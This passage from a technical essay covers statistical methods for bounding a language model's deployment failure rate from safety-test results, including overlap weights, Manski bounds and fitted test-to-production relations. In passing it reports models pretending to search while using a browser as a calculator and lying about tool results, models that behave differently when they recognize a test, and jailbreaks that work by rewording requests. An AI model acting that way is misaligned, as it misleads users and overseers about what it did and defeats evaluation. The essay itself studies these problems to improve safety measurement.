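Li and colleagues wanted to avoid cutoffs altogether. In their method, each person's weight is the probability that someone with those characteristics would belong to the opposite group. Applied to a safety test, this gives every test prompt a weight of 1 − e(x), the probability that it came from deployment, and every deployment prompt a weight of e(x). With equal pools, both weighted pools then have the same mix of inputs, which is the shared distribution:

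$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If an input is much rarer in one distribution than in the other, s(x) is roughly proportional to the smaller of the two frequencies, and it approaches zero as either frequency does. Unlike an importance weight, which has no upper limit, an overlap weight can't exceed 1, so no prompt can get an enormous weight just because the test has few like it.

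Li and colleagues used the same health survey to compare white and Asian adults. With ordinary inverse-probability weights, one woman with an unusually high body mass index had 32% of the total weight of all 1,522 Asian respondents. With overlap weights, no respondent had more than 0.08%, and the standard error of the estimated spending difference fell from $576 to $220.

Li and colleagues also proved that overlap weights have the smallest possible variance in large samples, among all weightings that give the two groups the same mix. Let f(x) be the combined population, and let h(x) be the factor by which a weighting increases or reduces the importance of each x. If outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

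$$\frac{\sum_x f(x)\,h(x)^2 \big/ \big[e(x)(1-e(x))\big]}{\left(\sum_x f(x)\,h(x)\right)^2}$$

This is smallest when h(x) is proportional to e(x)(1 − e(x)). Multiplying that by f(x), which is the average of p(x) and q(x) when the pools are equal in size, gives the formula for s(x). Crump and colleagues derived these weights in 2006 as the version of their method without a sharp cutoff. Li and colleagues later named them "overlap weights" and added a new justification, that the people the weights emphasize are often worth studying in their own right.

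For the four-kind example, the overlap weights are 0.0062 for each plain harmful request, 0.027 for each disguised one and 0.818 for each borderline question. The resulting mixture differs from both the test and the traffic:

| Mixture | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Borderline | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Deployment traffic | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 90% |
| Covered traffic | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
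| Shared distribution | 19% | 19% | 62% | 0% |

The failure rate over the shared distribution is about 5.2%, and the effective sample size is about 51, twice that of the importance weights. The standard error falls from 4.4 percentage points to 3.1 because the well-measured harmful requests get 38% of the weight, although they are only 10% of covered traffic.

The overlap-weighted rate of 5.2% is close to the covered traffic's 5.05% only because of the numbers invented for this example. If the model failed on 1% of borderline questions instead of 5%, the rate for covered traffic would be 1.45%, but the overlap-weighted rate would be 2.7%, which applies to a mixture that users would never encounter.

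The minimum-variance property of overlap weights is also less relevant here, because it concerns the difference between two groups that both have outcomes, and only the test responses have them. If outcomes were equally noisy everywhere, equal weights would give the lowest variance for a failure rate estimated from those responses alone. Equal weights give the raw rate of 2.7% and an effective sample size of 1,000. Overlap weights give a compromise between that rate, which is precise but describes only the test, and the rate for covered traffic.

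Li and colleagues also justify overlap weights on the grounds that, in medicine, the patients with the largest weights are often those whom some doctors would treat and others would not, so research on them is especially useful. This doesn't transfer well either, because no one faces a similar choice about whether a message should go into a benchmark or come from a user. The makeup of the shared distribution also depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the developer wrote. Adding 80 borderline questions to the test would raise their share of the distribution from 62% to 82%, even if the model and its users stayed the same. Two developers with different tests would therefore report rates for different distributions. The weights make more sense for comparing two models on a single test, since the distribution is then the same for both.

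When the scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights make the weighted average of every feature in the regression match exactly between the two groups. A developer could find that the weighted test and the weighted traffic have the same average length, number of turns and share of messages in French. This match is attractive, but it happens even when overlap is poor, as it did in the comparison of white and Asian adults, so it is no evidence that the test covers deployment traffic. Liu and colleagues add that with no overlap at all, these weights can't identify any effect.

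### Splitting the gap between test and deployment

The shared distribution is more useful for explaining a gap between two failure rates than for predicting either one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for models that perform worse on new data than on data like their training data. The method uses the shared distribution to separate the effect of a different mix of inputs from the effect of different outcomes on the same inputs.

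For a safety test, let r<sub>test</sub>(x) be the failure rate at input x in testing and r<sub>use</sub>(x) the failure rate at the same input in deployment. The two are equal if behavior is stable. The gap between the deployment rate and the raw test rate is then the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{E_s[r_{\text{test}}]-E_q[r_{\text{test}}]}_{\text{test-side mix}}\;+\;\underbrace{E_s[r_{\text{use}}]-E_s[r_{\text{test}}]}_{\text{behavior}}\;+\;\underbrace{E_p[r_{\text{use}}]-E_s[r_{\text{use}}]}_{\text{deployment-side mix}}$$

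The test-side term is the change in the failure rate when the mix of inputs moves from the test distribution to the shared one, with behavior as it was in testing. The behavior term is the change when behavior switches from testing to deployment, with the mix held at the shared distribution. The deployment-side term is the change when the mix then moves from the shared distribution to real traffic, with behavior as it is in deployment. The shared distribution is needed because behavior in testing and deployment can be compared only on inputs that occur in both.

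To calculate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two pools apart and use its scores as overlap weights. The following table shows the terms for the four-kind example, assuming that the model fails on one ordinary task in 10,000. It compares a case where behavior is stable with one where the model fails on 10% of borderline questions in use and 5% in the test.

| | Stable behavior | More failures on borderline questions in use |
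|---|---|---|
| Raw test rate | 2.70% | 2.70% |
| Test-side mix | +2.47 points | +2.47 points |
| Behavior | 0 | +3.12 points |
| Deployment-side mix | −4.66 points | −7.33 points |
| Deployment rate | 0.51% | 0.96% |

The behavior term correctly shows whether the model acts differently in use, but here it is much larger than the effect on the deployment rate. The extra failures on borderline questions add only 0.45 points to that rate, while the term is 3.12 points, because borderline questions make up 62% of the shared distribution and only 9% of traffic. Cai and colleagues also caution that the division between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how the shared distribution is defined. They found that other reasonable definitions led to similar qualitative conclusions.

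In one of their experiments, they trained models to predict from census data whether a person had a job, using training data that differed from the general population in two ways. The first model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy on the general population was 66%. Most of the drop was in the deployment-side term, which suggested that training on data from older people would help. A new model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%. The second model's training data included every age but had too many young people, and its accuracy was 69%. More of the drop was in the test-side term, which suggested that reweighting the existing data might be enough. A model trained on the reweighted data reached 80%.

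These two cases closely resemble structural and practical gaps in a safety test. If the test-side term made up most of the gap between a test and deployment, a developer could expect reweighting to help. If the deployment-side term were large, the test would need new kinds of prompts. A large behavior term could have several causes, such as a different system prompt or a model that recognizes tests, and neither reweighting nor more prompts of the same sort would fix it.

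An incomplete description of the inputs can also produce a large behavior term. Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia without data on their education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Much of the drop was in the behavior term, because people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of being employed in the two states. After the researchers added education to the data, a new model reached 70% in Maryland. For the same reason, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts could produce a large behavior term even if the model responded the same way to identical text.

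Making the two pools look more alike does not solve this problem. Using satellite images, Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a neural network to represent old and new images so that they are hard to tell apart. The mix terms shrank, as intended, but the behavior term grew, and the method was no more accurate on the new images than standard training. An evaluator who merges different kinds of prompts to improve overlap likewise shrinks the mix terms but enlarges the behavior term.

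The method's main limitation is that the behavior and deployment-side terms both contain r<sub>use</sub>, so a developer can calculate them only from graded responses to real deployment inputs. Before a model's release, the developer can calculate only the test-side term, using the test results and ungraded messages from an earlier model's traffic. After release, a random sample of graded responses gives the deployment rate without weights. The split adds an explanation of why the test was wrong, which the developer can use to improve the test for the next model.

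That explanation requires grading many deployment messages. Of 1,000 random deployment messages in the four-kind example, about 900 are ordinary tasks, which have no weight in the shared distribution. The rest have an effective sample size of about 54. With a sample that small and the noise from the test itself, the behavior term has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, too large to detect even the doubled failure rate on borderline questions. Oversampling deployment messages that resemble test prompts, and correcting for the oversampling with the weights, would reduce the grading required.

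## Bounds on the deployment failure rate

A developer who has to report a failure rate for all traffic, including untested inputs, can give a range instead of a single figure. The width of the range depends on what the developer assumes about the untested inputs.

### Why zero failures set no limit

Kaur shows that passing every prompt in a test does not by itself put an upper limit on a model's deployment failure rate, because all of the model's failures could lie in a region of inputs that is rare in the test and common in use. Suppose the model always fails in a region that makes up 99% of traffic but only 1 in 100,000 of the inputs from which test prompts are drawn. A test of 1,000 prompts will find no failures 99% of the time, even though the model fails on at least 99% of traffic. A larger test doesn't remove the problem, because the region could be rarer still.

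The developer therefore needs an assumption that links the two distributions. One such assumption is a cap on the importance weights. If no weight exceeds W, the reweighting identity gives

$$E_p[r(x)] = E_q\!\left[r(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] \le W\,E_q[r(x)]$$

If a model fails on none of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, its test failure rate is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. If no kind of prompt is more than W = 50 times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment failure rate is below 29%. A cap of 50 is optimistic, because it is the lowest possible when a classifier can tell test prompts from deployment traffic 99% of the time. If the test lacks some kind of deployment traffic, W has no finite value and this method gives no bound.

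Some researchers rely on a much stronger link. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collects 9,000 responses from each model to 90 prompts, then multiplies the failure rate by a request volume to predict the number of incidents. The prediction is right only if users' requests cause failures as often, on average, as those 90 prompts do. In the four-kind example, the same calculation predicts 27,000 failures per million messages, but the test results are compatible with any number from about 5,000 to 905,000.

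### The range with nothing assumed about untested traffic

Those two numbers come from splitting the deployment rate into a part that the test can estimate and a part that it can't. Let u be the uncovered share of traffic, r<sub>c</sub> the average failure rate on covered traffic, and r<sub>u</sub> the average failure rate on uncovered traffic. Then

$$\text{deployment rate} = (1-u)\,r_c + u\,r_u$$

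The test gives no information about r<sub>u</sub>, but a failure rate must be between 0 and 1, so

$$(1-u)\,r_c \;\le\; \text{deployment rate} \;\le\; (1-u)\,r_c + u$$

Statisticians call these limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) uses the same split to predict a new decision rule's performance from records of an old one. It estimates the covered part with importance weights and puts limits on the rest.

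In the four-kind example, u is 0.9 and the covered part contributes 0.505 percentage points, so the deployment rate is between 0.5% and 90.5%. The width of this range always equals u. Testing more prompts of the same kinds improves only the estimate of the covered part. Sampling error in the rate for borderline questions would by itself widen the range to between 0.07% and 92.3%. Testing a million more borderline questions would narrow it to about 90 points, but no further.

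These bounds, often called assumption-free, assume nothing about uncovered traffic but still require stable behavior on covered traffic and correct traffic shares. They also depend on how the developer categorizes inputs. For example, merging ordinary tasks with borderline questions makes u zero and shrinks the range to a single figure, 5.005%, even though nobody has tested an ordinary task. A developer who publishes such a range should therefore also publish the categories used to compute it.

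Grading can also widen the range, because developers often use language models to decide which responses count as failures. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines what can be inferred from such verdicts when the graders' errors can depend on one another in any way. Without some restriction on how graders respond to failures and non-failures, the verdicts are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%. When several models answer repeated versions of the same question, the useful information is which models agree across versions. Adding graders and counting votes is not the best remedy because a vote count discards that information.

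Even a wide range can settle a question if the answer depends on the lower end. Suppose a regulator allows a failure rate of up to 0.1%. Setting sampling error aside, the model in the example exceeds that limit because its failure rate is at least 0.5%, however well it handles ordinary tasks. Showing that a model meets the limit is much harder.

### Rare harms

The upper Manski bound can never be lower than u, the uncovered share of traffic. A developer can therefore use it to show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages only if the test covers more than 99.99% of traffic. Some harms are rarer than that. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 production turns, and a bound that low would require uncovered traffic to be under one turn in about 22,000.

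The developer would also have to demonstrate this coverage. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 user messages lack a counterpart in the test, the developer would need to draw about 30,000 messages at random and find a counterpart for every one. But if the new model answered those same messages without a failure, that would support, with the same confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and no test prompts or weights would be needed. The coverage check would be worthwhile only if the developer could reuse it for several models.

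For rare harms, then, the bounds become useful only with further assumptions about how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tested.

### Assuming that tests are harder than real use

The upper limit of 90.5% is far too pessimistic because it assumes that the model fails on every untested input, including ordinary requests such as editing a letter. A natural assumption is that the test is harder than real use, meaning that the model's failure rate on untested inputs is no higher than its average rate on test prompts. That average is 2.7% in the example, so the upper limit becomes 0.505% + 0.9 × 2.7%, or about 2.9%, and the width of the range falls from 90 percentage points to 2.4.

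The average test prompt is an arbitrary standard of comparison, and others give different limits:

| Ordinary tasks fail no more often than | Failure rate in the test | Upper limit on deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests | 10% | 9.5% |
| Borderline questions | 5% | 5.0% |
| The average test prompt | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Plain harmful requests | 1% | 1.4% |

The average also depends on which prompts are in the test. If the developer added 9,000 plain harmful requests and the model failed on 1% of them, the raw test rate would fall to 1.17% and the upper limit to about 1.6%, even though the model and its users had not changed. Comparing ordinary tasks with one fixed kind of prompt avoids this problem, because adding more prompts of that kind only makes the estimate of their failure rate more precise.

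The assumption is most credible for harms that a user has to ask for. A model is unlikely to explain how to build a weapon in reply to a question about a spreadsheet, and red-teamers choose prompts that they expect to cause failures. GPT-5.4's results mostly support the assumption, since its failure rates on Challenging Prompts were usually far above its production rates. The exception was extremism, which had no failures in the test and a few in production. A finite test can easily miss failures that rare, so this doesn't refute the assumption, but it shows why a developer should use an upper confidence limit for the test rate instead of the observed zero.

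The assumption has much less support for harms that nobody asks for. A test made of harmful requests might never reveal that a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, as OpenAI's models did. New tools can create more such cases. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not elicit risks from a new model's added abilities, and hard prompts collected from older models have the same weakness.

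Training can also make a hard test easy. A model trained to refuse well-known attacks may do better on those attacks than on new ones from users. Kaur distinguishes "behavioral safety", which is refusing particular wordings, from "structural safety", which is avoiding the harm however someone phrases the request. Published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or framing it as role-play. A model with only behavioral safety could pass a test of familiar attacks and still fail on reworded ones in deployment.

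Failures also do not necessarily increase with how harmful a request looks. Khan and colleagues discuss a general version of this assumption, called monotonicity, in which the average outcome never falls as inputs move up some ranking, such as a medical risk score. An evaluator might rank prompts by apparent harm and assume that the model fails least on ordinary tasks, which rank lowest. But in the four-kind example, the model fails on 1% of plain harmful requests and 5% of borderline questions, the reverse of the assumed order. The evidence is weak, since the 5% is one failure in 20 questions, but the pattern is plausible because a blatant request is easier to recognize and refuse than an ambiguous one.

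It is good practice to check whether existing data contradict an assumption of this sort. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, pair their main assumptions with a test that could refute them. They use a randomized trial of older diagnostic models to predict how patients would fare with a new one. One assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. To check it, they take the patients about whom one trial model was right and another was wrong. If those patients did better on average with the model that was wrong about them, the assumption is false. Passing the check doesn't prove the assumption true, because the assumption is about individuals and the check only compares averages for the models in the trial.

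A developer could run a similar check with an earlier model, comparing its failure rates on a random sample of traffic and on the test. If it failed more often in traffic, the assumption that tests are harder than real use was wrong for that model. The assumption could still be wrong for the next model even if the earlier one failed less often in traffic. The calculator behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no check on an earlier model would have found it.

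### Assuming that similar inputs fail at similar rates

Instead of comparing untested traffic with the test as a whole, an evaluator can compare each untested input with the test prompts closest to it. Ma and colleagues used this idea to bound the bias from trimming. Khan and colleagues apply it to the uncovered part of the Manski split and find an exact solution. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs, for example between their embeddings. The assumption, known as Lipschitz smoothness, is that

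$$|r(x)-r(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

for every pair of inputs, where the smoothness constant L is the most that the failure rate can change per unit of distance. Each test prompt x<sub>j</sub>, with estimated failure rate r̂(x<sub>j</sub>), then limits the failure rate at an untested input x:

$$\max\!\Big\{0,\ \max_j\big[\hat r(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\Big\} \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; \min\!\Big\{1,\ \min_j\big[\hat r(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\Big\}$$

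The evaluator averages each side over the uncovered traffic, multiplies by u, and adds the contribution of the covered traffic.

Khan and colleagues prove that the limits untested inputs place on one another never narrow the range further, so the calculation doesn't require solving a very large optimization problem. The direct route from a test prompt to an untested input is never longer than a route through another untested input, so the direct limit is always at least as tight. The formula therefore gives the tightest range that the assumption allows, once the failure rates of the tested inputs are known.

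Suppose the model fails 1% of the time on the test prompt nearest to some ordinary task, the distance between the prompt and the task is 0.3, and L is 0.5. The failure rate on the task can then be at most 1% + 0.5 × 0.3, or 16%. The same calculation with a minus sign gives −14%, so the lower limit is zero. A more distant prompt can sometimes give a tighter limit. For example, if the model never failed on a prompt at a distance of 0.31, the upper limit would fall to 15.5%. If 16% were the upper limit for every ordinary task, the deployment failure rate could be no higher than 14.9%.

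This is a large improvement on 90.5%, but the bound is still too loose to rule out rare harms. Even if the nearest test prompt never failed, a bound of 1 in 10,000 at a distance of 0.3 would require L to be about 0.0003. The failure rate would have to stay almost constant between the test prompts and everything users send.

### How the smoothness method performs

Khan and colleagues tried the method on two real datasets with simulated gaps in coverage. The first was a standard yeast dataset, with eight measurements and one of four labels for each item. The old rule picked labels at random, excluding any to which a simple model gave less than a 5% probability. The task was to estimate how often a new rule, which sometimes picked such labels, would be right.

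With L between 3 and 5, the range contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 65% to 71% of runs with 1,000 observations and 97% to 98% of runs with 10,000. The Manski range did so in 75% and 99%, respectively. Smaller values of L failed, which was sometimes detectable because the fitted outcomes at covered points changed faster than L allowed. The data contradicted L = 2 in 89% of runs with 10,000 observations but in none with 1,000. A safety test of ordinary size could similarly fail to show that L is too low.

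The second dataset recorded clicks on news articles on Yahoo's front page. Khan and colleagues imagined that the site had shown some users only the more promising articles, then estimated what the click rate would be if more of those users were shown the full selection. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points had no overlap. Simply extrapolating with a model overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski ranges, and with larger values of L they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from an experiment that showed articles at random.

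Both datasets suit the method better than prompts do. The Yahoo data describe each user with five numbers between 0 and 1, and at most a sixth of the points lacked overlap. The four-kind example lacks overlap for 90% of traffic, and a prompt embedding has hundreds of coordinates. Khan and colleagues point out that most points in a space with many dimensions can be far apart, which makes the limits loose. Estimating the limits also takes more data in more dimensions. In the worst case, the mean squared error shrinks no faster than n<sup>−2/(k+2)</sup> for n observations and k dimensions, so halving the error with embeddings compressed to 15 numbers could take about 360 times as many prompts. Standard methods for confidence intervals don't apply at such slow rates, and Khan and colleagues leave that problem open.

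Like Ma and colleagues, they recommend varying L and asking whether the largest value that still supports the conclusion is plausible. To show a deployment failure rate below 5%, with the same distance of 0.3 and the same 1% failure rate nearby, the developer in the example would need L to be no higher than about 0.13.

### Why smoothness is doubtful for text

Small changes in wording can have large effects on a language model's behavior, so L may have to be large. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and with the same request in the past tense 51% of the time, and the two prompts are 0.05 apart in an embedding. L must then be at least 10. With L = 10, any input more than 0.1 from every test prompt could have a failure rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the bounds for such inputs are no tighter than the Manski range.

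Large changes in wording can also have little effect. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered 100 math problems in several ways and by increasing amounts. The same model could tolerate heavy changes to the surface of a problem but fail when the instructions conflicted or the problem had an impossible premise. These were not safety prompts, but the results suggest that a single distance with a single L describes model failures poorly.

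A better distance might measure features that affect the model's behavior, such as whether a request conflicts with the system prompt or disguises its purpose, but building it would require knowing in advance what makes the model fail. It also could hardly vary smoothly, since a prompt either contains a conflicting instruction or doesn't. Khan and colleagues similarly warn that average outcomes may differ greatly from one category to the next.

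### Sensitivity analysis for omitted groups

Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, avoids distances by asking how different the omitted group would have to be to change a conclusion. For failure rates, the starting point is a rearrangement of the Manski split:

$$\text{deployment rate} - r_c = u\,(r_u - r_c)$$

The error from using the covered rate for all traffic is the uncovered share multiplied by the difference between the two groups. Huang works with treatment effects, where it can be hard to say how large a difference is plausible, and therefore restates the error in terms of variation. Translated to failure rates, its size is

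$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\left(1+C\,\frac{u}{1-u}\right)u\,V_c}$$

Here V<sub>c</sub> is the variance of the failure rate r(x) across covered inputs. R² is the share of the variance across all traffic explained by whether an input is covered. C is the variance within uncovered traffic divided by the variance within covered traffic. Huang recommends starting with C = 1 and then trying other values. The analyst varies u and R² to see which combinations would overturn the result.

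Huang's example is an experiment that gave cash grants to young adults in northern Uganda. Applicants had to complete a proposal and pass a screening, so the experiment left out people who lacked the motivation or connections to do so. Weighted to represent the rest of the region, the results showed that grants added 207 hours of vocational training and about 7,200 shillings of earnings. Huang summarizes each result's fragility with an "overlap robustness value", which was 0.37 for training and 0.18 for earnings. The training effect would vanish if the experiment had omitted 37% of the population and that omission explained 37% of the variation in effects. For earnings, 18% of each would be enough.

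The data already showed a larger gap than either figure, because 54% of the target population was outside the experiment's age range of 14 to 59. With u at 0.54, Huang's formula implies that the omission would need to explain only about 23% of the variation to erase the training effect, and about 4% to erase the earnings effect. Huang treats an observed gap like this as a minimum for u, because the experiment may also lack people who differ in unrecorded ways.

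Huang judges which values of R² are realistic by using groups in the experiment as benchmarks. Omitting a group as large and as distinctive as people under 18 would shift the training estimate by 193 hours, nearly the whole effect, and the earnings estimate by more than five times the effect on earnings. The conclusion about earnings is therefore much less secure than the one about training.

### Setting the parameters for prompts

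A developer can estimate u by sampling traffic and finding the share of messages with no counterpart in the test. As in Uganda, this estimate is a minimum, because two messages may match on topic, length and language but differ in some other way that affects failures.

R² is harder to set and, for failure rates, probably unnecessary. In the four-kind example, the failure rates of covered inputs have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points if every input of a kind fails equally often. With C = 1, coverage would have to explain about 57% of the variation in failure rates for the deployment rate to reach 10%. This is equivalent to the model failing on 10.55% of ordinary tasks, which is much easier to judge. The variance version also requires a failure rate for each prompt, which means collecting repeated responses. Single pass-or-fail results aren't enough, because their variance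 depends on the failure rate itself, so the developer can't set C separately.

Benchmarking carries over easily, but it can badly understate the effect of missing a kind of input. The developer would remove each tested kind from the covered traffic in turn and see how far the 5.05% rate moves. Removing plain harmful requests changes it by 0.21 points, disguised ones by 0.26, and borderline questions by 0.45. But if the model fails on one ordinary task in 10,000, leaving out ordinary tasks changes the rate by 4.5 points, ten times the largest benchmark. The tested kinds are all requests that someone thought might cause trouble, so the differences among them are a poor guide to how they differ from everything else. Graded traffic from an earlier model would be a better guide, because the developer could measure r<sub>u</sub> − r<sub>c</sub> for that model directly and then consider how much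 the new model might have changed it.

The analysis fails when u is 1. Huang writes that this happens when nobody in the target population resembles the people in the experiment, or when being in the experiment itself has an effect that no recorded characteristic explains. A language model that behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test would be an example of the second case. Every deployment input would then be uncovered, even one with the same wording as a test prompt, and the Manski range would run from 0% to 100%.

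## Predicting deployment rates from a fitted relation to test scores

Weights, trimming and bounds all work from a single model's test results. A developer that has already released several models also knows how often each one failed on a test and how often it then failed in production. If the two rates have moved together, the developer can fit a curve to them and use it to predict a new model's production failure rate from its test score. This method needs no importance weights, and the test doesn't have to resemble production traffic, but the relation between the two rates has to stay the same from one model to the next.

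### A line through three earlier models

Williams and colleagues made such a forecast from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts as a baseline for judging another method, which replays past user conversations with the new model. OpenAI writes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it uses the prompts for system cards and launch decisions. They also appear in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026). OpenAI does not say that it bases launch decisions on the fitted line.

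For each category of disallowed content, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\ln(\text{deployment rate}) = a\,\ln(\text{test rate}) + b$$

to three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then put in GPT-5.4's test rate. If the slope a is 1, halving the test rate halves the forecast. If it is 0.5, halving the test rate lowers the forecast by 29%, and if it is negative, a better test score leads to a worse forecast. Since zero has no logarithm, they added half a failure to every count and one to the number of responses.

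The table gives the results for all nine categories. Production rates are per 100,000 turns, and the slopes are calculated from the published rates.

| Category | Test failures, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Slope | Production rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 0.4 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 0.2 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
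| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 0.4 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 0.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Other sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | −1.0 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | −0.6 | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 0.8 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | unclear | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

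Seven of the nine forecasts were within a factor of about two of the actual rate, whereas the raw test scores were often hundreds of times too high. Most of this improvement seems to come from knowing the earlier production rates, and little from the test. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gives a closer forecast than the fitted line in five of the nine categories, and is never off by as much as a factor of six. Where the line did better, the margin was usually small. For violence, the line predicted 12.1 and the GPT-5.2 rate was 11.4, while the actual rate was 13.7.

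### Where the line failed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that test failures for non-violent wrongdoing (help with crimes such as fraud) fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, a statistically significant improvement. In production, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, about 16 times too low.

Part of the error arises because the test recorded no failures. The forecast depends on how that zero is adjusted, and therefore on how many prompts the test had. A forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 corresponds to roughly 300 prompts. With no failures in 100 prompts, the same line would have given about 1.8, and with none in 1,000, about 0.3. But chance can't explain the whole error, because no failures in 300 prompts is compatible with a true test rate of up to about 1%, for which the line gives around 3 per 100,000, a quarter of the actual rate.

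More likely, the test and the traffic contained different failures. OpenAI built the test set from known failures. Developers can fix those failures, or models can improve on them for other reasons, while failures on other inputs continue at nearly the same rate.

Extremism is a worse case because the test did not distinguish between the models. Every model had a test failure rate of 0.0%, while production rates went from 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and finally 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Fitting a slope requires at least two different test scores. If the adjusted scores had been identical, the best available forecast would have been the geometric mean of the earlier production rates, about 0.5. The published forecast of 0.1 suggests that the adjusted scores differed slightly, probably because the number of graded responses did. In that case, the slope reflects sample sizes rather than the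 models' behavior.

The two negative slopes are a different problem. Among the three earlier models, those that failed more often on the sexual-content prompts failed less often in production. Because GPT-5.4 did worse on the test, the fitted line predicted that its production failure rate would drop to 53.9, but the rate rose to 110.2. There is no obvious reason why failing a test more often would make a model safer in use, so the pattern is more likely to be chance, which three points can easily produce.

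Fitting two numbers to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the error. For non-violent wrongdoing, a standard 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −10 to 12, so the data hardly restrict it. Production rates also vary during a single model's deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the median change in a category's rate within one deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both failed on 0.9% of the test prompts about sexual content involving minors, but their production rates were 2.4 and 7.2.

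### Predicting only the direction

A developer might ask only whether a kind of failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared each model's raw test score with its predecessor's, without using the fitted line, and checked whether production rates had moved the same way. Nine categories and three successive releases gave 27 comparisons. In the 13 where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, scores on Challenging Prompts moved in the same direction as the production rate in 7, and scores on replayed conversations did so in 12.

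Three of the six misses were in the extremism category, where the test scores were tied and therefore predicted no direction. The prompts predicted the right direction in 7 of the other 10 comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The other three misses were all in the two categories with negative slopes.

For GPT-5.4 alone, replay and the test scores each predicted the direction of change correctly for 7 of the 9 categories. Replay's two errors were on harassment and sexual content, whose rates changed by factors of only 1.1 and 1.2. The test scores' two errors were on violent wrongdoing and extremism, whose rates changed by factors of 1.6 and 5.6.

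Predicting the right direction is also a weak success. Non-violent wrongdoing counts as a correct prediction because both rates fell, although one fell to zero and the other by a seventh. The fitted line would not have helped, since its forecasts were on the correct side of GPT-5.2's production rate in only five of the nine categories.

Replay's forecasts were also closer in size to the production rates in six of the nine categories. This comparison was not fully preregistered, because Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the production data. The correction made that baseline stronger.

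### What a stable relation requires

The earlier models' production rates include failures on every kind of traffic, tested or not, but a relation fitted to them avoids the overlap problem only if the new model follows the same relation. In the four-kind example, suppose three earlier models had test failure rates of 10.8%, 8.1% and 5.4%, and deployment rates of 2.06%, 1.54% and 1.03%. Each deployment rate is 0.19 times the test rate, so all three points lie on a line with a slope of 1 on log-log axes. For the new model, with its test rate of 2.7%, the line predicts a deployment rate of 0.51%.

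That forecast is right if the new model fails on one ordinary task in 10,000. If it fails on one in 20, perhaps because it misuses a new tool, the deployment rate is 5.0%, and the forecast is ten times too low. The fit to the earlier models is perfect in both cases. The developer is assuming that whatever changed the failure rate on test prompts also changed it in the usual proportion on untested inputs.

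This assumption is reasonable when successive models differ mainly in how well they follow the same rules, but weak when a model gains abilities. The method also needs data from earlier models. Williams and colleagues could use it for only nine of their 20 categories, because the other 11, which include lying about tool results and using a browser as a calculator, had no Challenging Prompts.

Developers also have good reasons to change their tests, but a new test has no past scores to fit. OpenAI introduced its production-based prompts after models had become too good at the standard tests, and it replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one before releasing GPT-5.4. Even if a test stays the same, a change in grading can make its old scores incomparable with new ones, which is why Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores.

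### From a few queries to many

Other researchers extrapolate from the number of queries in a test to the much larger number in use. A test might have a thousand queries and a deployed model might receive billions a day, so a failure too rare to show up in the test can still occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such failures from the failure rates of individual queries. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have, say, a one in a thousand chance of producing one, which repeated sampling or the model's output probabilities can reveal.

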